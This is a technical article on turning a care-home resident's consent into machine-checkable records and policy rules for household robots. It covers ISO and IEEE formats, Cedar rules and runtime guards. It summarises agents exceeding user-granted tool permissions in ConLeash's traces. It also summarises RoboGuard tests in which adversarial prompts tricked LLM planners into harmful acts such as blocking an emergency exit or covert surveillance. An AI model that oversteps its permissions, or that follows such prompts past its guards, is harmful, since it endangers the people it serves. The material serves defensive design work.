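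ISO is now turning this technical specification, a type of document published as guidance and open to feedback, into a full international standard. The second committee draft, *Structure of Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Processing Records* (2026), reached the end of its comment stage in June 2026. Consent is no longer in the title, but it is still in the stated scope. The 2023 text has been free to download since 2025, according to IsecT, a company that tracks these standards.

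ISO specifies the fields but leaves their contents open. If one manufacturer enters "pharmacy refill" as a purpose and another enters "repeat order", software cannot tell that they mean the same thing. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) supplies shared terms. *Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV)* (Pandit, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses data for "Summer Sale Offers". Another company's software may not know the phrase, but can treat it as marketing if the record links it to that broader term. *PrivDev* (2026) counts 235 classes of personal data in version 2.3 of the vocabulary. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains DPV, but it is not a W3C standard. Its core concepts describe how data is handled, so a robot maker would have to add terms for lifting, carrying and touching.

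IEEE 7012 reverses the usual arrangement, in which the company writes the terms and the customer accepts them. The engineering association IEEE published it on January 20, 2026, and lists it as an active standard (IEEE, 2026). The person's software offers a contract from a short public list that a neutral body keeps. The company's software can accept it, propose one alternative from the list, or refuse. Both sides keep identical copies, and the person's software records refusals too. This would let the woman set privacy terms for the manufacturer instead of inheriting whatever her daughter accepted. She could not use it to set terms for her daughter, because the second party must be an organization. A contract is also a poor model for consent to touch, because it creates obligations that a court can enforce, and she must be free to change her mind while the robot is holding her arm.

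The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, is the closest of these formats to rules that a policy engine can apply. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines permissions, prohibitions and duties for actions on an "asset", and constraints that narrow them. Most of the tuple translates easily. Permitted actions become permissions, exclusions become prohibitions, and the time window becomes a constraint. A pill box makes a sensible asset, but an elbow does not, because the woman would appear in the rule both as the party who grants permission and as a resource for others to use.

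Robot makers could define limits on force in an ODRL profile, a published set of terms that extends the language. They would still have to settle what some rules mean. Bonatti and Fornara (2026) point out that ODRL has no formal semantics (an exact mathematical definition of what each rule permits) and that its informal semantics leaves some cases unclear. Two policy engines could therefore give different answers about the same record. A W3C group is drafting a formal semantics, and minutes from W3C (2026) mention a roadmap for a third version of the language.

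### What carries over to robots

| What the record must cover | In the existing formats | What a robot needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed, when and how | Yes | Nothing; DPV can also show that someone acted for another person |
| Purpose | Yes, for data | Purposes of physical actions |
| Recipients | Of data | Recipients of objects |
| Place | Countries, or the device that stores the data | Rooms and zones |
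| Objects | Assets in ODRL | The owner of each object |
| Body region | No | Named regions, including left or right |
| Force | No | An upper limit |
| Reversibility | No | The least reversible outcome she has accepted |
| Software version | Only the version of the record format | Versions of the robot's skills |

Force is hard to record because few people could say how many newtons they would accept. If the woman says "lightly", the record should keep her word beside the number that an engineer or carer chose for it, so that somebody can question that choice later. Because comfort can change during contact, the robot should treat the number as a maximum and reduce the force whenever she reacts with discomfort.

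Reversibility is mostly a property of the action, so it belongs in the skill's description, and the consent record only needs a limit to compare it with. The record includes the software version to catch updates like the one in the previous section that taught a robot to recognize faces. Listing each skill's version is better than tying consent to the robot's entire software, which would require asking every consent question again after each bug fix. The manufacturer must then change a skill's version number whenever the skill does something new, but it has some incentive not to, since each change means asking customers again.

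### A record for the evening tablets

The layout below follows ISO's sections loosely and adds the entries for robots. It does not conform to any published standard.

```json
{
  "header": {
    "record_id": "R-0412",
    "format_version": "home-robot-1",
    "replaces": "R-0388",
    "current_state": "event-2"
  },
  "parties": {
    "affected_person": "resident-1",
    "consent_given_by": "resident-1",
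    "responsible_company": "manufacturer-1",
    "robot": "home-robot-1"
  },
  "purpose": "bring the evening tablets",
  "permitted": [
    {"action": "open_and_close", "object": "medicine cupboard",
     "places": ["kitchen"]},
    {"action": "pick_up_and_carry", "object": "pill box",
     "places": ["kitchen", "living room"]},
    {"action": "hold_out", "object": "pill box",
     "places": ["living room"], "recipient": "resident-1"}
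  ],
  "excluded": ["open the pill box", "tell anyone about a missed dose"],
  "time": {
    "daily": "18:30-20:30",
    "first_day": "2026-12-01",
    "last_day": "2027-02-28",
    "ends_early_if": ["prescription changes", "skill version changes"]
  },
  "confirm": "at each handover",
  "touch": {"body_regions": [], "max_force_newtons": 0},
  "least_reversible_outcome": "partially reversible",
  "may_pass_on_to": [],
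  "skill_versions": {
    "open_and_close": "2.1",
    "pick_up_and_carry": "4.0",
    "hold_out": "3.2"
  },
  "data": {
    "camera_purpose": "find the way and recognize the box",
    "keep_recordings": false,
    "remote_viewing": false
  },
  "notice": {
    "language": "en",
    "text": "I will bring your pill box to your chair every evening until the end of February. I will not tell anyone if you miss a dose."
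  },
  "how_to_withdraw": "say stop, wave the robot away, or tell a carer",
  "events": [
    {"id": "event-1", "type": "requested", "time": "2026-12-01T15:10"},
    {"id": "event-2", "type": "given", "by": "resident-1",
     "how": "spoken, after read-back", "time": "2026-12-01T15:12"}
  ]
}
```

If the first permission covered opening the cupboard but not closing it, the robot would have to leave the door open. The data entries are in their own block because the woman may want to change them separately, for example to let a remote operator help one evening. The empty "may_pass_on_to" list alone rules out the pharmacy errand.

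An empty list in this record means "none". Formats treat blanks differently, so the format has to define what every blank means. Haklidir's flag for passing on permission defaults to no, the cautious answer. Pandit, Krog and Lindquist's (2024) guide to the DPV, *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*, advises that software should assume a piece of data is necessary if the record doesn't state whether it is necessary or optional. A robot that treated blanks this way would assume permissions that nobody gave. For physical actions, a missing entry should make the whole record invalid.

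Software should also check the file itself for errors such as repeated labels. The sample record in Pandit and colleagues' article on the ISO specification lists two uses of data, payments and identity checks, under the same label in one JSON object. Many programs that read JSON keep only the last entry when a label repeats, so they would drop the payments entry without an error message. In a robot's record, the dropped entry could be an exclusion.

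### Two readings of "help me in the kitchen"

Suppose the woman says "the robot can help me in the kitchen", which is Haklidir's example of unclear scope. A language model could reasonably turn her sentence into either of these records.

| Entry | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Wash dishes, wipe counters, fetch what she asks for | The same, plus sort the cupboards and throw out old food |
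| Objects | Dishes and items she names | Everything in the kitchen |
| Time | While she is in the kitchen | Any time of day |
| Exclusions | Throwing anything away | None |
| Passing on | No | No |

The word "help" supports the narrow reading because it suggests she will be there doing something herself. A busy daughter might mean something closer to the wide reading. Haklidir scores ambiguity from 0 to 1, with about 0.8 for "keep the house tidy" and 0.3 for "daily care", but these values are illustrative and the paper has no method for measuring them. A score could prompt the robot to ask a question, but it would not show which question to ask.

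The software can draft both records, find the entries that differ, and ask about the one where a wrong guess would do the most harm, which here is throwing out food. It then reads the result back: "I will wash the dishes and wipe the counters while you are in the kitchen. I will not throw anything away." If the software had stored the wide record, the woman would hear that the robot will also throw out old food while she is in another room, and she could object before losing a jar of her sister's jam. If her answer is still unclear, the software should keep the narrow record.

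The robot should build this sentence from the stored entries, using fixed templates. If the language model that interpreted her words also paraphrases the record, it may change "discard" to "tidy up", and she will approve a sentence that does not match what the policy engine enforces. The whole record would take too long to read aloud, so the robot should cover the main actions, the permission most likely to surprise her, and the end date. The spoken sentence then serves as the notice, so the tablet record contains its text.

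### Versions, expiry and links

When the woman changes an answer, the software should write a new record and leave the old one intact. Otherwise nobody can tell later what she had agreed to on a particular evening. The guide by Pandit and colleagues suggests linking a record and its replacement in both directions. Software can also sign records and chain them together, as the Anumati protocol does.

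Each record collects several events over time, and software can easily pick the wrong one. The sample record in the same authors' article shows consent given on January 1, 2024 and withdrawn on April 20. A program that searched only for a "given" event would find one and proceed despite the withdrawal. The DPV group considered three ways to mark the current state and preferred to have the record identify the event that produced it, as "current_state" does above. A receipt is no substitute, because it shows the state on the day of issue. The sample receipt is dated January 31 but includes the April withdrawal, presumably by mistake. A real receipt from January would still show valid consent in May.

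The guide distinguishes how long the record is valid as a document from how long the consent lasts, and the policy engine must check the second. In the tablet record, the consent lasts three months, which is a guess at how long the woman's answer will stay reliable. With a shorter period, the robot would have to ask her more often. Once the consent expires, the robot should treat the record as if it did not exist, so it needs to ask her again some days before then or she may miss a dose.

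### Several people in one home

ISO's format allows exactly one data subject per record, and IEEE 7012 does not let a person sign one agreement with several parties. Haklidir's tuple also covers only one person, and the paper acknowledges that this reflects a Western idea of individual authorization. For cultures in which a family or community decides together, it suggests replacing the single person H with a group {H₁, …, Hₖ} and combining their answers with a "consensus function".

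The paper does not specify the function, and no single choice suits every decision. A majority vote may be fine for deciding when the robot vacuums, but three relatives cannot outvote the woman on whether it washes her. If everyone had to agree, one guest could stop the robot from using its camera to cross the living room.

For most actions, it is better to keep one record per person and have the policy engine check for a record from everyone the action affects. Suppose the morning carer keeps her lunch in the fridge. The woman's consent to a clear-out covers her own food, and the robot leaves the carer's box alone because it has no record from the carer. Separate records also make withdrawal simpler, because one person can change their mind without affecting the others' answers. A group entry is useful for things that people own or decide on jointly, such as a couple's furniture. ODRL allows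 a party to be a group of people, but the household would still have to choose how the group decides.

### What the record reveals

A detailed consent record is sensitive. The one above shows when the woman takes medication and where she sits at that hour, and a record for washing would show which parts of her body she needs help washing. Even a refusal can reveal something private, since "not the left shoulder" suggests an injury and "tell no one about a missed dose" suggests that she sometimes misses one.

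Pandit and colleagues report that ISO recommends keeping sensitive information out of records where possible, and otherwise masking it or using pseudonyms. The tablet record therefore has "resident-1" in place of a name and does not list the drugs. This protects the resident only partly, because the manufacturer knows which household bought the robot. A receipt is also meant to let her see what she agreed to, and masking makes that harder.

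Where the record is stored matters at least as much. Under ISO's scheme the organization keeps it, but the robot could store the physical entries locally and send the manufacturer only what it needs to be accountable for the data. The daughter's app should not display the record by default. The woman should be able to get a copy, because her consent decisions are her personal data.

### A correct record of a mistaken yes

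A stored "yes" doesn't prove that the person who gave it was willing or understood the question. Pandit and colleagues therefore treat the record as only a starting point for judging whether consent is valid.

Reading the record back to the woman doesn't close this gap, because it mainly tests whether the robot understood her. She may say yes out of politeness, or because she has lost track of a long sentence. Clinicians sometimes ask patients to repeat an explanation in their own words. For the few permissions that matter most, a robot could similarly ask her what she expects it to do, for example with old food. If she answers that it will put the food back in the fridge, the record is wrong even if she clearly said yes to it. A correct answer is better evidence than a yes, but only about old food on that afternoon.

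## Turning consent into rules that a policy engine can apply

The policy engine needs the consent record, rules that connect each entry in it to a proposed action, and a fixed procedure for applying those rules. Engineers already have languages for writing such rules, although most were designed for deciding which users may open which files.

Amazon's Cedar is one of the easier ones to read. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that each rule either permits or forbids something. It names a principal (whoever acts), an action and a resource (whatever the action concerns), and it can add conditions after the words "when" or "unless". For the last step of the evening tablets, the woman's record could become this rule:

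```
permit (
  principal == Robot::"home-robot-1",
  action == Action::"hold_out",
  resource == Object::"pill box"
) when {
  context.place == "living room" &&
  context.recipient == "resident-1" &&
  context.confirmed_now &&
  context.date >= 20261201 && context.date <= 20270228 &&
  context.minute >= 1110 && context.minute <= 1230 &&
  context.skill_version == "3.2" &&
  !context.prescription_changed
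};
```

Times are given in minutes after midnight, so 1110 means 18:30. The principal is the robot because it will carry out the action. A programmer used to office software might make the daughter the principal instead. Cutler and colleagues illustrate Cedar with a to-do-list application in which users may do anything to a list they own. If a robot maker copied that pattern, the daughter, as account holder, could do anything to whatever the account covers, including her mother's letters.

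Cedar also uses a schema, a list of the kinds of people, objects and actions in the application. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes how a validator compares each rule with the schema when someone writes it, so a misspelled condition such as "recipent" causes an error, but a wrong time or the wrong room passes the check. Cedar's tools can also compare two sets of rules and find a request that one allows and the other denies. A manufacturer that reorganizes its rules could use this to check that the update hasn't widened any household's permissions.

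### From a match to a decision

When the planner proposes an action, the robot's software describes it in the same terms, and the engine looks for matching rules. Cedar then resolves any disagreement in a simple way:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit rule matches) and (no forbid rule matches)

The engine denies every other request. The order of the rules does not matter, and the same request with the same data always gets the same answer. Default denial suits consent because the woman has not agreed to an action that nobody considered when she answered. The priority of "forbid" suits exclusions. If she lets the robot clear the table but excludes letters, no other permission can allow it to clear the letters.

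However, Cedar needs only one matching permission to allow an action, and many actions affect several people. If the robot proposes to keep a recording of the living room while the grandchild is visiting, the grandmother's permission alone would be enough. The robot's software should therefore run Cedar separately on each affected person's rules.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) notes that if a rule causes an error during evaluation, the engine ignores that rule. Ignoring a permission only makes the robot do less, but ignoring a prohibition can let it do something it should not. Suppose the rule that protects the woman's mail refers to the owner of an envelope, and the robot cannot work out who that is. The engine ignores the rule, but a general permission to clear the table still applies, so the robot may take her mail. Cedar's validator prevents most such errors if the robot supplies all the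 data that the schema requires. A robot maker should still have the system deny any request for which a prohibition fails to evaluate.

Cedar answers only "allow" or "deny", whereas the engine described by Qin and colleagues can also modify an action or escalate it. A robot maker can add those answers in a layer around Cedar, which could work through each request in this order:

1. If an exclusion matches, deny the action and don't ask the person again.
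2. If everyone affected has given a matching permission, allow it.
3. If a narrower version of the action would have permission and still do the job, modify the action and check the new version from the start. For example, the robot could bring the tablets with the remote operator's video switched off.
4. Otherwise, escalate to the person whose permission is missing, and deny the action if nobody answers.

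Escalation preserves default denial because the robot does not act while it waits for an answer. Actions justified by something other than consent, such as calling an ambulance for someone unconscious, need separate rules that don't depend on a consent record.

### Three requests

At 19:00 on December 10, 2026, the woman is alone in the living room and has just said yes to her tablets. The robot proposes to hold out the pill box. The time is minute 1140 of the day, the date falls within the three months, and the place, recipient and skill version match. No prohibition applies, so the engine allows the action.

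An hour later, the daughter asks through her app whether her mother has taken the tablets. The record excludes telling anyone about a missed dose, and a programmer might translate that into a rule that applies only when the woman has missed one. The daughter would then get a cheerful "yes" on most evenings and a refusal on the others, and she would soon learn what a refusal means. The rule has to cover the whole topic:

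```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"tell",
  resource == Topic::"evening dose"
) unless { context.recipient == "resident-1" };
```

The engine denies the request, as it would if the woman had taken every tablet. The exception at the end lets the robot remind the woman herself.

The following evening, the planner proposes the pharmacy refill. No exclusion or permission matches it, so the engine escalates to the woman, and she says yes. The software must then determine whether her yes covers only this order or also the next one.

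### Making a reusable rule from an answer

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for software agents. Its system, ConLeash, sits between an agent and tools such as email and file storage, which the agent reaches through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Most such agents let the user allow a tool once or always. A user who tires of the prompts and picks "always" for a file search in the sales folder also allows searches of every other folder.

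ConLeash turns each call into a boundary with four parts:

φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩

Here lᵢ is where the data comes from, lₒ is where it goes, τ marks whether it is sensitive, and E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. Locations have an order. A single file lies within its parent folder, which lies within the whole computer, and the internal network counts as narrower than the internet. A new call φ falls within an earlier grant φ′ if each of its parts does:

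φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′ and lₒ ⊑ lₒ′ and τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′

Suppose the user has let the agent read ordinary files in a project folder. Reading another ordinary file there passes the containment test. Deleting a file fails because deletion has a different effect from reading, and reading a file of passwords fails because passwords are more sensitive than ordinary files. In either case, ConLeash asks the user and offers narrower or broader permissions, such as for this file, this folder or the folder above. The user's choice becomes a new rule for later calls.

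The woman's answer about the refill could work in the same way. She might allow only this order, further refills of the same prescription from the same pharmacy until February, or any order from any pharmacy. If she picks the second option, the robot wouldn't need to ask next month, but it would ask again if the pharmacy changed.

When several stored rules cover a call, ConLeash applies the most specific ones and prompts the user if those rules conflict. A narrow permission can therefore override a broad refusal, which Cedar never allows. Users can also set fixed prohibitions that no permission overrides, such as "never send files outside this folder". A robot should store a person's exclusions as fixed prohibitions.

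Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces (sequences of tool calls) containing 3,538 calls. The agent stayed within what the user had allowed in 203 traces, went beyond it in 640, and broke a fixed prohibition in 141. ConLeash let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without prompting the user and caught 99.4% of the calls that went too far, including all 1,440 that crossed a boundary. The calls it missed broke prohibitions that its rule language could not express, such as a ban on inviting people from outside the company to calendar events.

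These figures overstate the system's performance because a language model wrote the traces and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore mainly measures the accuracy and consistency of the language model that labels each call. Fifty recorded work sessions from six software developers provide stronger evidence. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 crossings in them (95.5%), but the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to decide what counted as a crossing.

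Sixteen people also tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but ConLeash's lasting permissions applied only within a boundary. Earlier answers settled 41.9% of the calls without a new question. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine used AI agents at least daily, so the study is weak evidence of how an 82-year-old would cope with a choice of three permissions read aloud.

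All these tests used software tools. A robot version of ConLeash would need boundaries for the physical entries in the consent record, such as room, body region and force. It would also need time limits such as "allow for today", which ConLeash cannot express.

Some of those parts have no natural order from narrower to wider. Permission to work in the kitchen includes the kitchen counter, but permission for a firm touch does not include a gentle one. A woman who wants a firm grip under her arm while she stands up may hate a gentle touch in the same place while she is watching television. Designers should use the containment test only where the wider permission includes the narrower one, and ask separately about the rest.

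Speed would also be a problem. ConLeash checked its rules in 8.2 milliseconds per call, but the language model took 4.69 seconds to label each call. A robot can't pause that long before every reach, so its makers would have to label its skills in advance and leave only the object, the place and the people to recognize on the spot.

### Duties and waivers

Permissions and prohibitions cover what a robot may do, but some entries in a household's list describe things it must do, such as calling for help. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that the established languages XACML, Rego and Cedar express only permissions and prohibitions. The system it proposes, AgenticRei, adds duties, waivers that lift a duty in particular circumstances, and rules about which rule takes precedence.

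| Language | Answers | When rules disagree | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML, an older standard written in XML | Permit, deny, "not applicable" or "indeterminate" | The author picks a method, such as "deny overrides" | Can attach a duty to a decision, but does not track it |
| Rego, a general-purpose policy language | Whatever the author defines | The author writes the logic | Only as data in the answer |
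| Cedar | Allow or deny | Forbid always wins | None |
| AgenticRei | Permissions and prohibitions, plus duties and waivers | Explicit rules of precedence | Tracks them after the decision |

The criticism is a little harsh on XACML, which has long had a simple form of duty and several ways of settling conflicts. With Rego, an engineer could return "modify" or "escalate" directly, but would have to program default denial correctly. Cutler and colleagues found Cedar about 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications, but the difference would hardly matter for a home robot with a few hundred rules.

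AgenticRei would be useful in the woman's home for a rule such as "after the robot steadies her during a stumble, it must tell the carer". A waiver could lift this duty when the carer is standing next to the woman. AgenticRei can also reason about classes of things, so a prohibition on moving mail would cover postcards without mentioning them. Its demonstrations are worked examples for software agents, and nobody has yet shown it controlling a robot.

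A mistaken duty is also riskier than a mistaken permission, because it makes the robot act, whereas a permission does no harm until the planner uses it. The manufacturer might, for example, add a duty to report every missed dose to the family. The woman's exclusion should take precedence over that duty, and someone has to write that precedence into the policy.

### Exceptions that begin with "unless"

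SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are the closest thing to a rule language for care robots. They take the form "when this happens, do that, unless this condition holds", so that lawyers and carers can read them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must start dressing someone within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open.

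*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine such rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation center. Under one of them, the robot shares a patient's data by default with whoever asks, unless the patient did not consent or the person lacks authorization. If the software has no entry for consent and treats "did not consent" as false, an authorized person gets the data anyway. It would be safer for the robot to refuse unless it finds a valid consent.

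Another rule concerns a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot should ask permission to keep the door open, unless "permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Under the rule as printed, a robot that has not yet asked would never ask. The condition seems reversed and should presumably apply once the robot has asked.

Four experts on SLEEC rules reviewed the set. The software gave the expected response in all 750 randomized tests, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds. But De Sanctis and colleagues derived the expected responses from the rules, so the tests could not reveal mistakes in the rules. They also simulated everything the robot perceived. They demonstrated only one rule, about pauses between exercises, on a real humanoid robot.

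The word "unless" can be ambiguous when a rule has several exceptions, as in this example: "When she stands up, steady her elbow, unless the elbow is sore, in which case offer the other arm, unless she says stop, in which case let go." Suppose her elbow is fine and she says stop. In the software by De Sanctis and colleagues, a later exception counts only if the earlier ones are also true, so the robot would keep hold of her. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the language so that the outermost true exception decides, and the robot lets go. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with an explicit "if, then, else" because of this ambiguity. In a robot that touches people, "stop" should in any case be a separate rule that no other rule can override.

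### Checking rules against each other

SLEEC tools look for contradictions in the rules before the robot is switched on. They translate the rules into logic and search for a situation in which the robot cannot obey all of them. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), they also find sets of rules that prevent the robot from doing something it should be able to do, or permit something it should not do. Feng and colleagues applied such a tool to 233 rules from nine projects and reported 62 issues. The people who wrote the rules, including an ethicist, a lawyer and engineers, were co-authors of the study. The tool misses some conflicts that arise only through a chain of rules.

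Calinescu and colleagues show how consent can be turned into rules for a home robot that supports someone with mild impairments. If the robot finds the person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time. Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. These rules conflict if the person does not agree to a call after a fall and the alarm goes off one minute after the fall, because the robot must then call by minute three but must not call before minute four.

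A second check reveals a worse problem. The robot would never call for an unconscious person, who needs help most, because she cannot agree to the call. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person responds and does not agree, and it shortens the ban to one minute. The shorter ban removes the conflict with the smoke alarm, but after one minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the person's wishes, even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict without weakening her refusal.

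A tool can find a conflict between rules but cannot decide whose interest should prevail. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case in which one rule requires the robot to notify a caregiver and another blocks the message, so preventing harm conflicts with respecting autonomy and privacy. The woman's exclusion about missed doses would conflict in the same way with a duty to tell her carer, and she is the right person to settle that conflict.

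### Translating ordinary language

Few residents will write rules in Cedar, so software has to translate what they say. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this step for laboratory robots. A language model turns a written safety rule into six fields: the type of constraint, the substances, the actions it applies to, the condition to check, the severity and the response. An instruction not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite should become a check on pouring, transferring and mixing that blocks the action if the container already holds the other substance. A compiler then builds a monitor that passes, modifies or blocks each movement.

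The researchers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical references and experts, and paraphrased them to get 812 examples. They trained the translator on some kinds of source and tested it on another to see how well it worked on unfamiliar writing. It was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule applies to, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both omissions and false additions. It reproduced the rule's exact condition in only 23.1% of cases, although some of the mismatches may be equivalent conditions written in different notation.

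In a replay of 100 simulated scenarios, the translated rules caught 41 of the 70 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 safe ones. Hand-labeled rules caught 54 and wrongly flagged 4. The other 16 unsafe scenarios needed kinds of checks the system lacked, so better translation would not have helped. Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%, but the higher figure is for an untrained version of the translator, not a robot without any guard. All the experiments were simulated.

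The weakness with conditions matters for consent because people often state their limits as conditions. If the woman says the robot may wipe the counters "while I'm in the kitchen" and the translator loses the last part, the robot will have permission to wipe them when she isn't there. LabGuard rejects a translation that it cannot compile, which is safe only for permissions. If a robot rejected a badly translated refusal and carried on, the refusal would have no effect. The robot should instead tell the woman that it has not understood and leave the whole category of objects alone until she explains.

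ConLeash had the same difficulty. The 16 participants wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and the system correctly compiled and enforced 45. The failures included "don't touch my photos", which was too vague. For a robot in a living room, it is unclear whether that rule forbids dusting the frames.

ConLeash also tests its rules, a method that could help robots. It asks a language model for a rule and, in a separate request, for test cases with expected answers. The software runs the tests and has the model try again if any fail. A robot could read a few of these cases aloud, for example "If there is a birthday card on the table, I will leave it there." The woman can judge that sentence more easily than a rule.

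### Confident mistakes

A policy engine can follow its procedure perfectly and still give a harmful answer. Suppose the woman collapses one evening and a paramedic asks the robot whether she has taken her tablets. The rule about her evening dose matches, so the engine denies the request without asking anyone. Adding a permission for emergencies would not help, because in Cedar a prohibition always wins. The exception has to go into the prohibition itself:

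```
unless { context.recipient == "resident-1" || context.paramedic_present }
```

She was probably thinking of her daughter when she asked for the exclusion, but the robot should not assume that. Somebody should ask her about paramedics while she is well. A designer can also list situations in which the robot must be able to speak or act, and use a SLEEC-style checker to test whether the rules prevent it from doing so.

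A wrong label is harder to detect because the rules are correct. Suppose the woman agrees that the robot may recycle the supermarket leaflets on the table, but her letters are off limits. A hospital has sent her an appointment letter on glossy paper with a large logo, and the camera software labels it a leaflet. The engine therefore applies the permission for leaflets instead of the prohibition on letters, and allows the robot to recycle it. The log will show a valid consent and no error. Running the check again would produce the same result because the engine receives only the label.

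The robot can reduce this risk by requiring more certainty for permissions than for prohibitions. It might treat a piece of paper as a leaflet only if the camera software assigns that at least a 95% probability, and as a letter if there is even a 5% probability that it is one. Anything that could be either stays on the table. This doesn't help when the software assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, so the robot should put the leaflets in a pile beside her chair and let her look through them before they go in the recycling.

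## Making the robot obey the decision

A policy engine's refusal has no effect unless the enforcement point can keep the command from reaching the motors. Engineers can put that point in any of four places.

| Position | What software can see there | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner output | The whole plan, in words or code | A plan, before anything moves | Whatever changes or goes wrong once the robot starts |
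| Skill call | One named action with its object, place and recipient | That action | Movements that don't match the skill's name |
| Robot middleware | Which program sends which kind of message | Messages from programs without permission | Bad commands from a program that has permission |
| Motor controller | Positions, speeds and forces | Any movement | Anything that depends on what an object is or whose it is |

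Suppose the woman has agreed that the robot may steady her by the left elbow when she stands up, but not hold her by the waist. The plan might only read "help her out of the chair", without specifying a body part. The skill call specifies the act, the person and the elbow. The middleware, which carries messages between the robot's programs, shows only that a program is sending commands to the arm. The motor controller has the exact forces but can't distinguish an elbow from the back of a chair.

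The skill call is therefore the best place to apply a consent record. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate that would suit this position:

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁(M, a, s, t) ∧ C₂(M, a, s, t) ∧ … ∧ Cₘ(M, a, s, t)

M is a signed description of the robot's task, a is the proposed action, s is the current state and t is the time. Each C is one check, such as whether the task is unexpired, whether the object and place are on the signed lists, or whether a number is within its limit. The robot takes the action only if every check passes. The signed description can include alternatives, such as two approved corridors, but the planner cannot add others later. A robot maker could add the affected person's consent as another check.

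The gate also returns a reason for each refusal, such as an expired task or an object outside the permitted set. The robot could use this reason when seeking consent again, either asking the woman to renew an expired permission or asking her about the unlisted object.

### Filtering the plan

In *AutoRT*, an early example of plan filtering, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) ran a fleet of Google DeepMind robots in four office buildings over seven months. A language model proposed tasks based on what each robot's camera showed, following a written "robot constitution" that discouraged, among other things, interacting with people and handling sharp objects. A model then reviewed the proposals using a second prompt.

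The researchers judged 31 of 259 proposed tasks unsuitable. The filter removed 17 of these but also 28 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. Human operators rejected the remaining 14 unsuitable tasks. Ahn and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot guarantee that a model follows its instructions, and that some human supervision remains necessary.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which relies less on a model's judgment. A language model that never receives the user's words turns a few safety rules and a map of the surroundings into constraints such as "never enter region 3". The constraints are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. Conventional software then compares the plan with the constraints. If the plan violates them, the robot follows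 the constraints instead. The researchers prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed, but they do not prove that the model wrote the right constraints.

Tests of RoboGuard used prompts designed to trick the planner into harmful acts, including blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. In simulation, the strongest prompts prepared in advance succeeded 92.3% of the time without the guard and 2.3% with it, and the guarded robot still completed every safe task. When attackers could also inspect the guard's internal state, they succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

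The failures came from constraints the model missed. In some scenes, it had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. One of RoboGuard's three rules was to respect privacy, and a model could miss constraints there too. It might forbid filming in the bathroom but not filming a bank statement on the kitchen table.

### Following an action from request to override

A plan filter finishes checking before the robot moves, but the framework by Qin and colleagues keeps checking afterwards. Suppose the woman leans back from her dinner and the planner proposes to clear her plate and scrape the leftovers into the bin.

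1. The planner requests declared skills. In the paper's example, a grasping skill needs a visible object, a ready arm and a "manipulation" permission, and the robot undoes it by releasing the object and retracting the arm.
2. Admission software checks that each skill is registered, has the permissions it needs, and is suitable for the current setting. It can accept, reject or defer the request, or escalate it. A scraping skill that engineers have cleared only for simulation would fail here.
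3. The policy check looks at the particular request, including the object, place, speed and force. It might allow the robot to carry the plate but make it move more slowly near a person. This is where the software would consult the woman's consent record, which might cover the plate but not the food.
4. Once the arm moves, a watcher compares sensor readings with the rules and the expected progress. If she reaches for her fork, the watcher should pause the robot.
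5. Recovery software chooses what happens next. It can retry a limited number of times, return to a safe state, switch to a less risky mode, end the task so that the planner can start again, or ask for human help.
6. A human can approve an action beforehand, approve only escalated ones, interrupt at any time, take control, or review the record later. The manufacturer or operator chooses which of these apply.

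The framework would need some changes to enforce consent. A "manipulation" permission specifies a type of action but not whose consent the robot needs, so each request would also have to name the affected person and the object's owner. Recovery would need a separate category for refusals. Trying again is sensible when the gripper slips off a plate, but if the woman has pulled the plate back, a retry would override her refusal.

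The human override also has to distinguish between people. In a factory, a supervisor may be in charge. At this dinner table, the woman should be able to interrupt the robot even if her daughter's account controls it, and the daughter should not be able to approve something her mother has refused.

### Keeping one route to the motors

The no-bypass result of Qin and colleagues applies to every request r that reaches the motors:

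Admit(r) = true and Check(r) ∈ {allow, modify}

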